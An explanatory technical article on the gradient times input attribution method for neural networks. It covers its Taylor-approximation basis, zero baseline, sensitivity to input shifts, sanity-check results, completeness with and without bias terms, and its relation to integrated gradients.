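# Gradient times input and its sensitivity to input shifts

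## What is gradient times input, and what question does it answer?

Gradient times input is a method for explaining a single prediction of a neural network. It scores each input feature, such as a pixel or a word, by multiplying the feature's value by the gradient of the network's output with respect to that feature. The gradient alone measures sensitivity, or how fast the output changes when the feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. The product is meant to measure contribution, or the share of the output that the feature's actual value accounts for. Because the score depends directly on the input value, adding the same constant to every input can change the scores even where the predictions stay the same.

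Gradient times input is a feature attribution method, which means it divides the credit for one prediction among the input features. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, a review of gradient-based methods, that there are infinitely many ways to divide the credit, because there is only one prediction and many unknown scores. Many methods are therefore possible, and each needs some further principle to pick one division.

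### From the network to the saliency map

A network that classifies images takes a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, xₙ) and passes it through layers of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives, adds its own constant (the bias term) and applies an activation function. A common activation function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The final layer of neurons produces one number per class, the class score, and the softmax function then converts these scores into probabilities that sum to one.

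An attribution method explains a single number f(x), usually the class score before the softmax. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) maximised this score to generate images of a class, because the probability of a class can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall. A probability near one also has almost no room left to rise, so its gradient is close to zero however strong the evidence. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) used scores from before the final softmax or sigmoid (a similar squashing function for a single output) to avoid this kind of weakening of the gradient.

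The gradient is the list of partial derivatives ∂f/∂xᵢ, one per feature. Backpropagation, the algorithm also used to train networks, computes all of them in one pass from the output back to the input. Simonyan and his co-authors took the absolute value of each derivative, kept the largest of the three colour channels at each pixel, and displayed the result as an image called a saliency map. A small change to a pixel that is bright in the map would change the class score a lot.

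### The product and what it estimates

Gradient times input changes one step of that recipe:

score of feature i = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

The method takes the derivative at the actual input x. It needs a forward pass to compute the output, a backward pass to compute the gradient, and one multiplication per feature. The scores keep their signs, so a positive score marks evidence for the class and a negative score marks evidence against it. For colour images, Shrikumar and her co-authors added up the three channel scores at each pixel. In text, each word enters the network as an embedding, a learned vector of numbers, and the word's score is the sum of gradient times input over the vector's components.

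Suppose a single neuron computes f(x) = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ + 1), with x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 2. The sum inside the ReLU is 5, which is positive, so the output is 5 and the gradient is (2, −1). A saliency map of absolute gradients would show 2 and 1, while gradient times input gives 6 and −2.

The justification for multiplying comes from a first-order Taylor approximation, which replaces the function near x by a straight-line estimate:

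f(z) ≈ f(x) + Σᵢ (zᵢ − xᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ

Now let z be the same input with feature i set to zero and everything else left alone. All the terms of the sum vanish except one, and rearranging gives

f(x) − f(x with xᵢ = 0) ≈ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

So the score estimates how much the output would fall if the feature were zero. Shrikumar and colleagues interpreted the product this way in 2016. Koenen and Wright (2023), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, which describes an R package, set all the features to zero at once. The same products then roughly divide f(x) − f(0) among the features, ignoring the remainder that the linear approximation misses.

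Setting one feature to zero, running the network again and subtracting gives the exact fall in the output. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) call this procedure Occlusion-1 in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*. They show that the result equals xᵢ times the average of the derivative as the feature moves from zero to its actual value. Gradient times input replaces that average with the derivative at the actual value. This is faster, because Occlusion-1 needs a new forward pass for every feature, and an image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 of them.

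The error in gradient times input depends on how much the slope changes as an input moves to zero. In the neuron above, setting x₂ to zero raises the output from 5 to 7, which matches its score of −2. Setting x₁ to zero makes the sum inside negative, so the ReLU returns zero and the output falls by 5, although the score for x₁ is 6. Gradient times input can also miss an effect entirely. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Attributing a deep network’s prediction to its input features* (2017) gives the example of min(x, 5) at x = 8, where the function is flat. The gradient and the product are both zero there, although moving x to zero would lower the output by 5.

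The same post, by the team behind integrated gradients (a method that averages the gradient over a path of inputs), gives an example from a real image classifier. The network recognised a fireboat with a probability of 0.999961, but the products over all the pixels summed to 0.000046. When the team dimmed the photograph step by step towards black, the probability stayed nearly flat until brightness fell to about a fifth of the original. The gradient at full brightness therefore reflected almost none of the rise that had produced the prediction. This is an extreme case because the network's output was the softmax probability, which has to flatten near one, but the team reports the same flattening for other outputs and other networks.

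### Sensitivity and contribution

A linear model shows most clearly how multiplying by the input changes what a score means, because its slope never changes and the Taylor estimate is exact. Simonyan and colleagues used a linear model to motivate the plain gradient, and considered it easy to see that the size of a pixel's weight defines its importance. But The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog points out that people who work with linear regression commonly inspect the coefficient times the feature value. These two measures of importance can give opposite answers.

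Ancona and colleagues illustrate this with two investments, x₁ and x₂, that determine a person's total capital in ten years, C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂. If the person puts $100,000 into x₁ and $1,000 into x₂, the total is $115,000.

| Investment | Amount | Gradient | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 100,000 | 1.05 | 105,000 |
| x₂ | 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 |

(The paper misprints the last figure as 1,000; the total of 115,000 requires 10,000.) The gradient for x₂ is almost ten times the gradient for x₁, but the product for x₁ is more than ten times the product for x₂. Both rankings are valid, since the gradient is for deciding where to put the next dollar and the product is for explaining where the 115,000 dollars came from.

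Ancona and colleagues draw a general distinction from this. Local attribution describes how the output responds to infinitesimal changes around the input, and global attribution describes a feature's effect on the output relative to a baseline. The plain gradient is local and gradient times input is global. They add that the two tasks converge only when the model is linear, which seems to conflict with a linear example in which the rankings are reversed. They do prove that the global methods they compare all give the same scores for a linear model.

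Koenen and Wright use "global" and "local" the other way round. They call the coefficients of a linear model global because they hold for every input, and the products of coefficients and input values local because they belong to one particular input. The terms "sensitivity" and "contribution" avoid this clash.

Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, use a picture of a car to distinguish sensitivity analysis from a decomposition of the output. Sensitivity analysis addresses "what makes this image more/less a car?", whereas a decomposition addresses "what makes this image a car?" They describe gradient times input as treating a feature as relevant if it is present in the data and the model reacts to it. A pixel with a value of zero therefore gets no score even if the network is highly sensitive to it, and neither does a bright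 pixel to which the network is insensitive.

Several years later, the confusion was still common enough that Yasin et al. (2024) argued against it in *Is Saliency Really Captured by Gradient?* They write that gradients measure sensitivity by definition, and their experiments found that gradients do not necessarily identify the features that matter to a prediction. Multiplying by the input partly addresses this objection because it takes the feature's actual value into account, but the gradient still comes from a single point.

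### Zero as the hidden baseline

The investment example works partly because zero dollars means no investment. A feature's contribution is always measured against a baseline, an input that stands for "feature absent". Ancona and colleagues explain that an ordinary network cannot leave a feature out. It needs a number in every position, so some number has to represent absence, and that number may also occur as a real value of the feature.

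The formula for gradient times input fixes the baseline at zero, so the user doesn't choose it. There is some disagreement over this description. Ancona and colleagues hold that the method implicitly uses a zero baseline, while the Google post describes gradient-based attribution as having a baseline only slightly different from the input, and "too close" to it. The two descriptions are compatible if they refer to different steps of the method. The gradient gives the slope in the immediate surroundings of x, and multiplying by xᵢ then extends that slope from xᵢ to zero.

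The meaning of zero depends on how the data was prepared. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, zero is black, and a black pixel always gets a score of zero, even when its blackness identifies the object. Simonyan and his co-authors trained their network on images centred on zero, so for that network an all-zero input is the average training image. In the handwritten-digit experiments of Ancona and colleagues, the background is −1 and the pen stroke is 1, so zero is a mid-grey that is neither background nor stroke.

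Gradient times input suits DNA better. The usual encoding gives each position four numbers, a 1 for the base that is present and a 0 for each of the other three. Multiplying by the input therefore keeps the gradient for the base that is present and sets the rest to zero, which is close to what one would want from a measure of presence.

Ancona and colleagues defend the choice of zero because it is roughly neutral. If a network has no bias terms and its activation functions map zero to zero, an all-zero input produces an output of exactly zero for every class. They report that in practice the output is often near zero even with bias terms, so they consider the choice "reasonable, although arbitrary". Koenen and Wright warn that a zero input may not be neutral for the prediction and may lie outside the range of the data.

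### Where the method came from

Papers credit gradient times input to two different sources, each with some justification. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026), a paper on attribution in large language models that still uses the method as a comparison, traces it to 2014 work by Misha Denil and co-authors. Ancona and colleagues credit the 2016 paper by Shrikumar and her co-authors.

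Denil, Demiraj and colleagues (2014) wanted to extract the most telling sentences from film reviews. In *Modelling, Visualising and Summarising Documents with a Single Convolutional Neural Network*, they scored each sentence by multiplying its embedding by the gradient with respect to that embedding. In *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents*, Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas (2014) spelled out the version for words, representing each word as a column of zeros with a single 1 at its place in the vocabulary and taking the derivative with respect to that 1. By the chain rule, this derivative is the dot product of the word's embedding and the gradient with respect to that embedding.

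The calculation is gradient times input, with two differences. They differentiated the training loss under a deliberately inverted label, whereas later users differentiate the class score, and they took the absolute value for words. They described their procedure as the saliency technique of Simonyan and colleagues with a modified objective, and did not present the product as a new idea. Jantsch and colleagues explain the multiplication as a way to account for the magnitude of the input, but in the 2014 papers it comes from taking the derivative.

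When Denil and colleagues used the method to pick at most a fifth of the sentences in each review, a separate classifier still judged the reviewer's opinion correctly 82.84% of the time, compared with 83.04% on full reviews and 73.20% on randomly chosen sentences.

Shrikumar and colleagues multiplied the gradient by the input on images to compare the result with their own method, DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input. They objected that gradients are zero in flat regions, even when the inputs affect the output. In their toy network, the output is 0.1 when both inputs are −1 and 0.5 when both are zero. At −1, an inactive ReLU makes both gradients zero, so gradient times input is also zero for both inputs. A test on synthetic DNA showed the same weakness at a larger scale. The network had to detect sequences containing two patterns, GATA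 and CAGATG. DeepLIFT highlighted both, but gradient times input missed GATA.

The product did better than the plain gradient, though. The paper shows the maps side by side for a network trained on small photographs from 200 classes and concludes, from a comparison by eye, that multiplying by the input leaves saliency maps "substantially improved".

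## Why do the maps look sharper, and does the sharpness come from the model?

Shrikumar and her co-authors judged by eye that multiplying the gradient by the input improved the maps. Plain gradient maps leave a lot of room for improvement because they are usually speckled, with bright pixels scattered over the whole picture. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) suggest that the speckle appears because the derivatives fluctuate sharply with tiny changes to the input. They gradually moved a photograph towards a noisy copy that a person couldn't tell from the original. The derivatives for a single pixel changed significantly along the way, although the network classified every image correctly.

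Smilkov and colleagues agree that multiplying by the input tends to give simpler and sharper pictures, but say it is unclear how much of the sharpness comes from the photograph. A black-and-white edge in the photograph can produce an edge in the product map even where the gradient has none.

### How the picture gets into the map

The product is zero wherever the pixel is zero, regardless of the gradient. Everywhere else, the pixel's brightness scales the gradient, so the image's own pattern appears in the map.

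Suppose a row of five pixels crosses a white pen stroke on a black background, with 0 for black and 1 for white. The table shows the row multiplied by two invented sets of gradients, A and B, which have opposite signs at every pixel.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Gradient A | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.7 |
| Input × gradient A | 0 | −0.05 | 0.4 | −0.54 | 0 |
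| Gradient B | −0.6 | 0.9 | −0.7 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| Input × gradient B | 0 | 0.09 | −0.7 | 0.45 | 0 |

Gradient A is largest on the black background, at pixels 1 and 5, so you can't find the stroke by looking at it. After multiplying by the input, the two largest scores are at pixels 3 and 4, where the stroke is. The same happens with gradient B. If the map shows only the size of each score, A and B give similar pictures of a stroke, even though each part of the stroke counts for the class in one and against it in the other.

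### What happens when the background is no longer zero

If the clean outline depends on a background of zeros, noise in the background should spoil it. Kindermans, Müller and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digit images (*Investigating the influence of noise and distractors*, 2016). They scaled the pixels to between 0 and 1 and added noise with a standard deviation between 0 and 0.8. Their classifier was a multilayer perceptron (a fully connected network) with 200 hidden ReLU units. They compared the plain gradient with the z-rule, a form of layer-wise relevance propagation that they prove equal to gradient times input for networks of this kind.

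Without noise, the product map was very crisp, which they attribute partly to the inputs being zero. It got worse as the noise increased. The plain gradient map had considerable background noise from the start but stayed quite stable, which they take as a sign that the network kept using the same pixels. The row of five pixels shows how the product can change so much when the model does not. If noise raises pixel 1 from 0 to 0.5 and gradient A stays the same, the pixel's score jumps from 0 to 0.4, the same score as the fully white pixel 3.

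This was a preliminary comparison by eye on one small network, but Kindermans and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect the result. They describe the data as a signal plus distractors:

x = a·s + distractors

Here s is the quantity that a neuron should detect, and the vector a describes how the input changes when s changes. A linear neuron with weights w recovers s if w·a = 1 and w cancels the distractors. The weights therefore depend on the distractors as well as the signal.

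For example, let x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, where d is a disturbance that affects both inputs. The weights (1, −1) recover s exactly. If s = 1 and d = 3, the input is (4, 3) and gradient times input gives scores of 4 and −3. The second input contains no signal, but it gets a large score because the neuron uses it to subtract the disturbance.

In the terms of Kindermans and colleagues, the product treats the whole input as signal. It sets a = x/(w·x), which is (4, 3) in this example, so no part of the input is treated as a distractor. They conclude that the rule assumes noise-free data in which "all input directions are informative". The plain gradient also has a problem here, since it gives x₂ a weight of −1 and does not show where the signal is.

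Whether −3 is a bad score depends on what the explanation is for. The neuron does subtract 3, and Kindermans and colleagues accept that the product is a valid decomposition of the function the network computes. The product is misleading only as a guide to which inputs carry information about the class. They also expect it to be more reliable for neurons in higher layers, because earlier work had found less noise there.

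### Maps from networks with random weights

A more direct way to find out how much of a map comes from the model is to replace the model's learned weights with random numbers and recompute the map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) did this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* with Inception v3, an image classifier trained on the large photograph collection ImageNet. They started at the output and worked down through 17 blocks of the network, recomputing the maps at each step.

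For a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the gradient times input map still showed the bird's structure after several blocks of the model had been randomised. This resemblance to the original map also showed up in the three measures Adebayo and colleagues used: the rank correlation of the absolute scores, a comparison of edge directions, and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local patterns in two images. They plotted these results as curves, but for calibration they also reported that, over 50 photographs, the average similarity between a gradient times input map and pure random noise was within 0.0025 of zero on every measure.

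When Adebayo and colleagues kept the signs, however, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. The row of five pixels shows the same pattern, since the sizes there follow the picture while the signs follow the gradient.

Another experiment in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* used no network. The researchers multiplied ImageNet photographs by pairs of unrelated random vectors and found that the input dominated the product. They conclude that methods that multiply gradients by the input "could conceivably mostly return the input" when gradients look noisy, as they tend to.

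Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on digits with shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the training set. Such a network has learned nothing useful about what a digit looks like, so it only guesses on new images. The signs in its gradient times input maps changed, but the digit was still clearly visible. They thought an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation.

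#### How much of the resemblance comes from black pixels?

In *A Note about*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) responded to an earlier version of this work, which had reported correlations of nearly 1.0 on MNIST. They studied integrated gradients with a black baseline, which, like gradient times input, multiplies by the pixel value. The correlation curves of the two methods coincide on the multilayer perceptron that Adebayo and colleagues trained on MNIST. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black, so they score zero under any network. Two lists of random positive numbers have a rank correlation above 0.8 if the same half of the positions in each list is set to zero.

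When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation dropped to about 0.4 as soon as they randomised the output layer, and stayed there. The brightness of the stroke alone could explain the remaining correlation, because multiplying the same image by two different random vectors gave an average correlation of 0.424 on the non-black pixels. With the signs restored, the correlation fell to 0.0.

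They conclude that the fault lies in how people measure and display the scores, and they recommend showing positive and negative scores separately. That is good advice for digits, which are always white on black. For photographs, Smilkov and colleagues found that absolute values of the gradient gave clearer pictures, perhaps because the sign depends on context. The gradient is positive for a white ball on a dark background and negative for a dark ball on a bright one. But taking absolute values also hides most of what randomisation changes.

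#### Taking the multiplication out

In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) computed integrated gradients with and without multiplying by the input. On an Inception network, the maps without the multiplication looked random from the third randomised layer onwards, and their SSIM with the original was almost half that of the maps with it. This is the clearest evidence that the multiplication itself makes the input image visible in the map, though it comes from a small number of images.

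The effect disappeared for text. Kokhlikyan and colleagues trained BERT, a language model, to classify the sentiment of film-review sentences, and randomised its layers in the same way. The median similarity to the original scores was close to zero with or without the multiplication. An embedding has no recognisable outline, and positive and negative scores can cancel when they are summed over its components. Kokhlikyan and colleagues advise users to compare the maps with and without the multiplication, which takes almost no extra computation because the gradient has already been calculated.

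The input image also stays visible in the maps when the network is intact and only the class changes. Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, gave a trained network an image of a 3 and drew gradient times input maps for several digit classes. The 3 was clearly visible in all of them. The colours did carry information about the class, because the maps for 7 and 5 had positive scores on pixels one would expect in those digits and negative scores on pixels one would not.

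Gupta and Arora's remedy is to make the classes compete for each pixel. A pixel keeps its positive score only if no other class gives it a higher one, and its negative score only if no other class gives it a lower one. The method sets all other pixels to zero. With random gradients, the predicted class rarely gives a pixel the highest or lowest score, so the map is almost blank. They found this when they reinitialised any layer of VGG-19, another ImageNet classifier. They judged the trained network's maps comparable in quality to those from ordinary gradient times input.

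#### Doubts about the test

A method can also do well on the randomisation test because its maps are noisy. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, prove that maps of uninformative noise easily get excellent scores when SSIM measures the similarity, since two unrelated noise maps don't resemble each other. Gradients in ReLU networks are statistically much like noise, and so is the product of gradient and input. In their version of the test, gradient times input did better than guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network. But guided backpropagation was substantially better at finding the regions that change the prediction when blurred.

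Binder and colleagues also argue that some resemblance is legitimate. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of smooth lake, the patch should score low whether or not the upper layers are random. This weakens the inference from the bird experiment, where the lower layers were intact for much of the experiment. It doesn't apply to the random-vector experiment, which used no network.

Some edges in a product map are already in the gradient before it is multiplied by the input. Adebayo and colleagues worked out the gradient for a network with a single layer of 3 × 3 filters, followed by ReLUs and a sum. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine nearby ReLUs are active. That pattern is the same throughout a uniform region and changes at an edge, so the gradient shows edges even if the filter is random. They suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks. These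 edges come from the model's architecture rather than from anything it learned.

### Features that can never get credit

Multiplying by the zeros in the background removes noise from the map, but it also removes anything meaningful there. A handwritten 4 has a gap at the top between its two vertical strokes, and closing the gap turns it into a 9. Suppose a pixel in the gap has a gradient of −2 for the class "4", so filling it with white ink would lower the class score by about 2. The pixel's value is zero, so gradient times input gives it an attribution of zero. In the experiment by Kindermans and colleagues, the plain gradient marked this gap as important, along with the gap at the bottom, which would make an 8 if closed. Gradient times input assigned almost nothing to the area outside the digit.

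Smilkov and colleagues make the same objection, using the example of a black ball on a white background. If zero stands for black, the map will never highlight the ball. They also give the main argument for multiplying, which is that in a linear model, weight times value is a sensible measure of a feature's contribution, and a feature at zero contributes nothing. They found merit in both arguments, so they published their maps with and without the multiplication.

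*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) applies this defence inside a network. A zero-valued input adds nothing to a linear layer's output, so the method passes no relevance back to it.

The defence is correct about the arithmetic, but it depends on treating a zero input as a missing feature. Consider a neuron that detects darkness, f(x) = ReLU(1 − x), where x is the brightness of one pixel. For a black pixel, the output is 1, the gradient is −1 and the product is 0. The whole output comes from the bias term, so in this sense the pixel contributed nothing. But a white pixel would have reduced the output to 0, so it is also reasonable to say that the neuron responded because the pixel was black. The two answers differ in whether they treat the zero as a placeholder for a missing feature or as a real value, an ambiguity that Ancona and colleagues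 describe.

In other kinds of data, a zero is even less like an absence. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, trained a network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a simple chaotic model whose three variables x, y and z trace a butterfly-shaped path. Between the two wings, x and y are close to zero, and a small change in either can greatly change the path that follows. Gradient times input shrinks the scores of x and y towards zero in this region, even though the forecast is especially sensitive to them there.

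Bits are another example. In *On the interpretability of neural network decoders*, Bödeker, Kusters and Müller (2025) studied networks that correct errors in quantum computers. The inputs are the results of repeated checks, coded as 0 or 1, and a 0, which means the check found nothing wrong, can be informative too. A relevance rule that multiplies by the input could never assign relevance to a zero, which they call "an obvious sign of bias". Their main analysis uses approximate Shapley values, which measure each bit's contribution relative to its average value, so a zero can get a score.

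Bödeker and colleagues also tried layer-wise relevance propagation with a special rule for the input layer that avoids multiplying directly by the input. The maps were noisy. The bits that signalled the error scored highest, but neighbouring bits that had not flipped also got relevance, and the team thought these should not have mattered much.

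## Do the scores add up to the model's output?

In the darkness detector ReLU(1 − x), the whole output for a black pixel came from the bias term. In the neuron ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ + 1), only part of the output does. Its scores of 6 and −2 add up to 4, while its output is 5, and the missing 1 is the bias term.

An attribution method is complete if its scores always add up to the output, or to the difference between the output and the output at a baseline. Wang and colleagues list "conservative" and "summation-to-delta" as other names for the property. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) consider completeness clearly desirable when people use the output as a number, such as an estimated insurance premium, and not just to pick the top class.

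Completeness alone does not make an explanation useful. A method that gave every pixel an equal share of the class score would be complete, but it would not show which pixels mattered. Wang and colleagues caution that such conditions may not be enough to produce a meaningful explanation.

### Networks without bias terms

Gradient times input is complete for ReLU networks that have no bias terms. To prove this, first multiply the whole input by a positive number α. A weighted sum with no added constant also gets multiplied by α. So does the output of a ReLU, because αz has the same sign as z. The first layer therefore passes on α times its old outputs, the second layer does the same with those, and so on up to the class score:

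f(αx) = α · f(x) for every α > 0

Mathematicians call such a function positively homogeneous of degree 1. Now differentiate both sides with respect to α. By the chain rule, the left side gives the sum of xᵢ times the derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ at the point αx, and the right side gives f(x). Setting α = 1 gives

Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ = f(x)

The left side is the total of the gradient times input scores. Srinivas and Fleuret prove the same result in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) by taking α slightly above 1. The argument applies only if the gradient exists at x, and it can fail to exist only where the sum inside some ReLU is exactly zero.

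Since f(0) is zero in such a network, both versions of completeness hold. The scores can still be wrong about single features. With the bias removed, the neuron above outputs 4, which matches the sum of its scores, but setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by 4, not by x₁'s score of 6.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) show in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* that the proof covers not only plain ReLUs but also leaky ReLUs, which shrink negative values instead of removing them, average pooling and max pooling. Max pooling fits because it passes on the largest of several values, which stays the largest when all of them grow by the same factor.

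### The part that goes to the biases

Most networks do have biases, and these stay the same when the input grows. If the biases grow by the same factor as the input, however, the output does too. Differentiating as before gives Srinivas and Fleuret's identity for ReLU networks with biases, where b is the list of all the biases in the network:

f(x) = ∇ₓf · x + ∇_b f · b

The first term is the sum of the gradient times input scores. The second is the sum of each bias multiplied by the gradient of the output with respect to that bias. A gradient times input map leaves out the second term. For the neuron ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ + 1), the two terms are 4 and 1.

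In a linear model, the second term is the intercept, which is the same for every input. In a deep network, it varies with the input, because a hidden neuron's bias affects the output only when its ReLU is active, and then by an amount that depends on the layers above. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore warn that a network's biases can't be combined into one constant. The second term also generally differs from f(0), so the scores don't have to add up to f(x) − f(0) either.

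Some biases have no effect on the map. Srinivas and Fleuret give the example of w₁ · ReLU(w₀x + b₀) + b₁. Changing b₁ changes the output but not the gradient, so two networks whose outputs differ by 100 could have identical maps.

Some of the constants in a network aren't stored as biases. Batch normalisation, a common layer in image classifiers, subtracts a stored mean μ from each activation, divides by a stored standard deviation σ, multiplies by a learned number γ and adds a learned number β. In a trained network, this multiplies the activation by γ/σ and adds the constant β − γμ/σ. Srinivas and Fleuret call such constants implicit biases and report that in practical networks, those from the stored averages are often much larger than the explicit biases. Deleting the explicit biases from a network with batch normalisation could therefore leave most of the gap between the summed scores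 and the output.

The identity can be extended to smooth activation functions by defining an implicit bias as whatever part of the output gradient times input doesn't account for. The identity then holds by definition, so it is no longer very informative about the network.

Srinivas and Fleuret's own method, FullGrad, also accounts for the biases. In a convolutional network, which slides the same small filters across the image, each bias contribution has a position and can go on the map. The input and bias contributions together add up to f(x). *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that this total includes the output at zero, so it differs from the change in output from the baseline. The final FullGrad map adds up to neither, because the method takes absolute values and rescales each map before adding them. Srinivas and Fleuret prove that one score per pixel can't in general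 have all the properties they want. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) keeps the input and bias contributions separate, with one gradient times input map per class and an exact total for the biases.

#### A neuron with a threshold

The bias contribution can be far larger than the output. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses the neuron ReLU(x − 10) as an example, which outputs zero until x passes 10.

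| x | Output | Score of x | Bias contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10.01 | 0.01 | 10.01 | −10 |

The input rises by 0.02 and the output by 0.01, but the score jumps from 0 to 10.01. The identity holds in both rows; in the second, 10.01 − 10 = 0.01. But the map shows only the score, which is about a thousand times the output. The split between score and bias also depends on where the input's zero is set. If the input were x − 10, the same neuron would need no bias, and the second score would be 0.01.

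Saturation, the flatness that gave min(x, 5) a score of 0, causes the opposite error. The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) outputs 1 at x = 2, but x gets a score of 0. The identity assigns the entire output to the outer constant 1.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues designed integrated gradients to avoid both problems. The method follows a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x and averages the gradient along the way:

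IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. Summed over all features, the integrand is the rate at which the output changes along the line. Integrating that rate gives the total change, so the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′).

For ReLU(x − 10) at x = 10.01, with a baseline of zero, the slope is 0 until x reaches 10 and then 1 for the last 0.01. The average slope is therefore 0.01/10.01, and multiplying it by 10.01 gives a score of 0.01, which equals the output. For 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, with the same baseline, the slope is 1 from x = 0 to x = 1 and 0 from x = 1 to x = 2. The average slope is 0.5, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which also equals the output.

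A computer approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at a series of points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the result within 5%, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system. They advise users to check that the scores add up and to use more points if they don't. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) acknowledges that gradient times input isn't complete but uses it for all its visualisations of the input because integrated gradients takes more computation.

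#### When the two methods agree

The extra gradients are unnecessary if the slope is the same all the way from zero to the input, as it is in a ReLU network without biases. Shrinking the input towards zero never changes the sign of the sum inside a ReLU, so no ReLU switches on or off along the line.

Hesse and colleagues go beyond the linear case that Ancona and colleagues had proved, to functions that are homogeneous of degree k, with k at least 1:

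f(αx) = αᵏ · f(x)

Differentiating both sides with respect to xᵢ gives α · ∂f/∂xᵢ(αx) = αᵏ · ∂f/∂xᵢ(x). Dividing by α gives the gradient at every point on the line in terms of the gradient at the input:

∂f/∂xᵢ(αx) = αᵏ⁻¹ · ∂f/∂xᵢ(x)

With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients then becomes

IGᵢ(x) = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ(x) · ∫₀¹ αᵏ⁻¹ dα = (1/k) · xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ(x)

A ReLU network without biases has degree k = 1, so gradient times input and integrated gradients give identical scores. The function x₁ · x₂ has degree 2. At (3, 2) its output is 6, but gradient times input gives each feature a score of 6, for a total of 12. Integrated gradients gives each feature half that score, 3, so the total equals the output.

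*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that the methods are also related outside this special case. If a model is smooth enough, any attribution method that satisfies the common conditions of completeness, sensitivity and linearity equals gradient times input plus a remainder, which is zero for linear models. The paper suggests that known faults of gradient times input, such as acting as an edge detector, may therefore also affect methods that satisfy completeness.

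### What it costs to remove the biases

Hesse and colleagues trained three image classifiers on ImageNet, each with and without biases. Their ResNet-50 was a variant built to train without normalisation layers, so batch normalisation added no implicit biases. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images whose correct label is among the five highest-scoring classes. The last two columns show how far gradient times input was from integrated gradients with a zero baseline.

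| Network | Top-5 accuracy with biases | Top-5 accuracy without biases | Difference with biases | Difference without biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

Removing the biases lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 1.4 percentage points. Hesse and colleagues found this small drop somewhat surprising, since earlier work had indicated that biases are important. They guess that the networks learn some kind of averaging that compensates for the missing biases.

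The difference for each feature is the gap between the two scores divided by the size of the integrated gradients score. Features with integrated gradients scores near zero can therefore raise the average a lot, so a figure of 97.8% doesn't mean that the two maps have nothing in common. The fall to almost zero is still clear evidence for the theorem. The small remaining differences come from approximating the integral numerically.

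#### The masking tests

Hesse and colleagues also tested whether the scores identify the pixels AlexNet uses. They gradually replaced each image with a heavily blurred copy, in an order set by the scores, and measured the area under the resulting curve.

The "keep positive" test blurs the pixels with the least positive scores first, so good scores should keep the class score high. "Keep negative" is the equivalent for negative scores, where a lower class score is better. The other two tests measure accuracy and ignore the signs of the scores. "Keep absolute" retains the pixels with the largest scores, and "remove absolute" blurs them first. The table gives the results for AlexNet without biases. Expected gradients is a version of integrated gradients that uses random samples, and only one sample was used here.

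| Method | Keep positive (higher is better) | Keep negative (lower is better) | Keep absolute (higher is better) | Remove absolute (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 7.38 | 2.21 | 21.83 | 11.68 |
| Integrated gradients, 128 steps | 7.38 | 2.21 | 21.79 | 11.68 |
| Expected gradients, one sample | 5.41 | 3.19 | 19.47 | 13.19 |
| Plain gradient | 3.87 | 4.34 | 19.75 | 11.25 |
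| Random scores | 3.81 | 3.81 | 13.52 | 13.50 |

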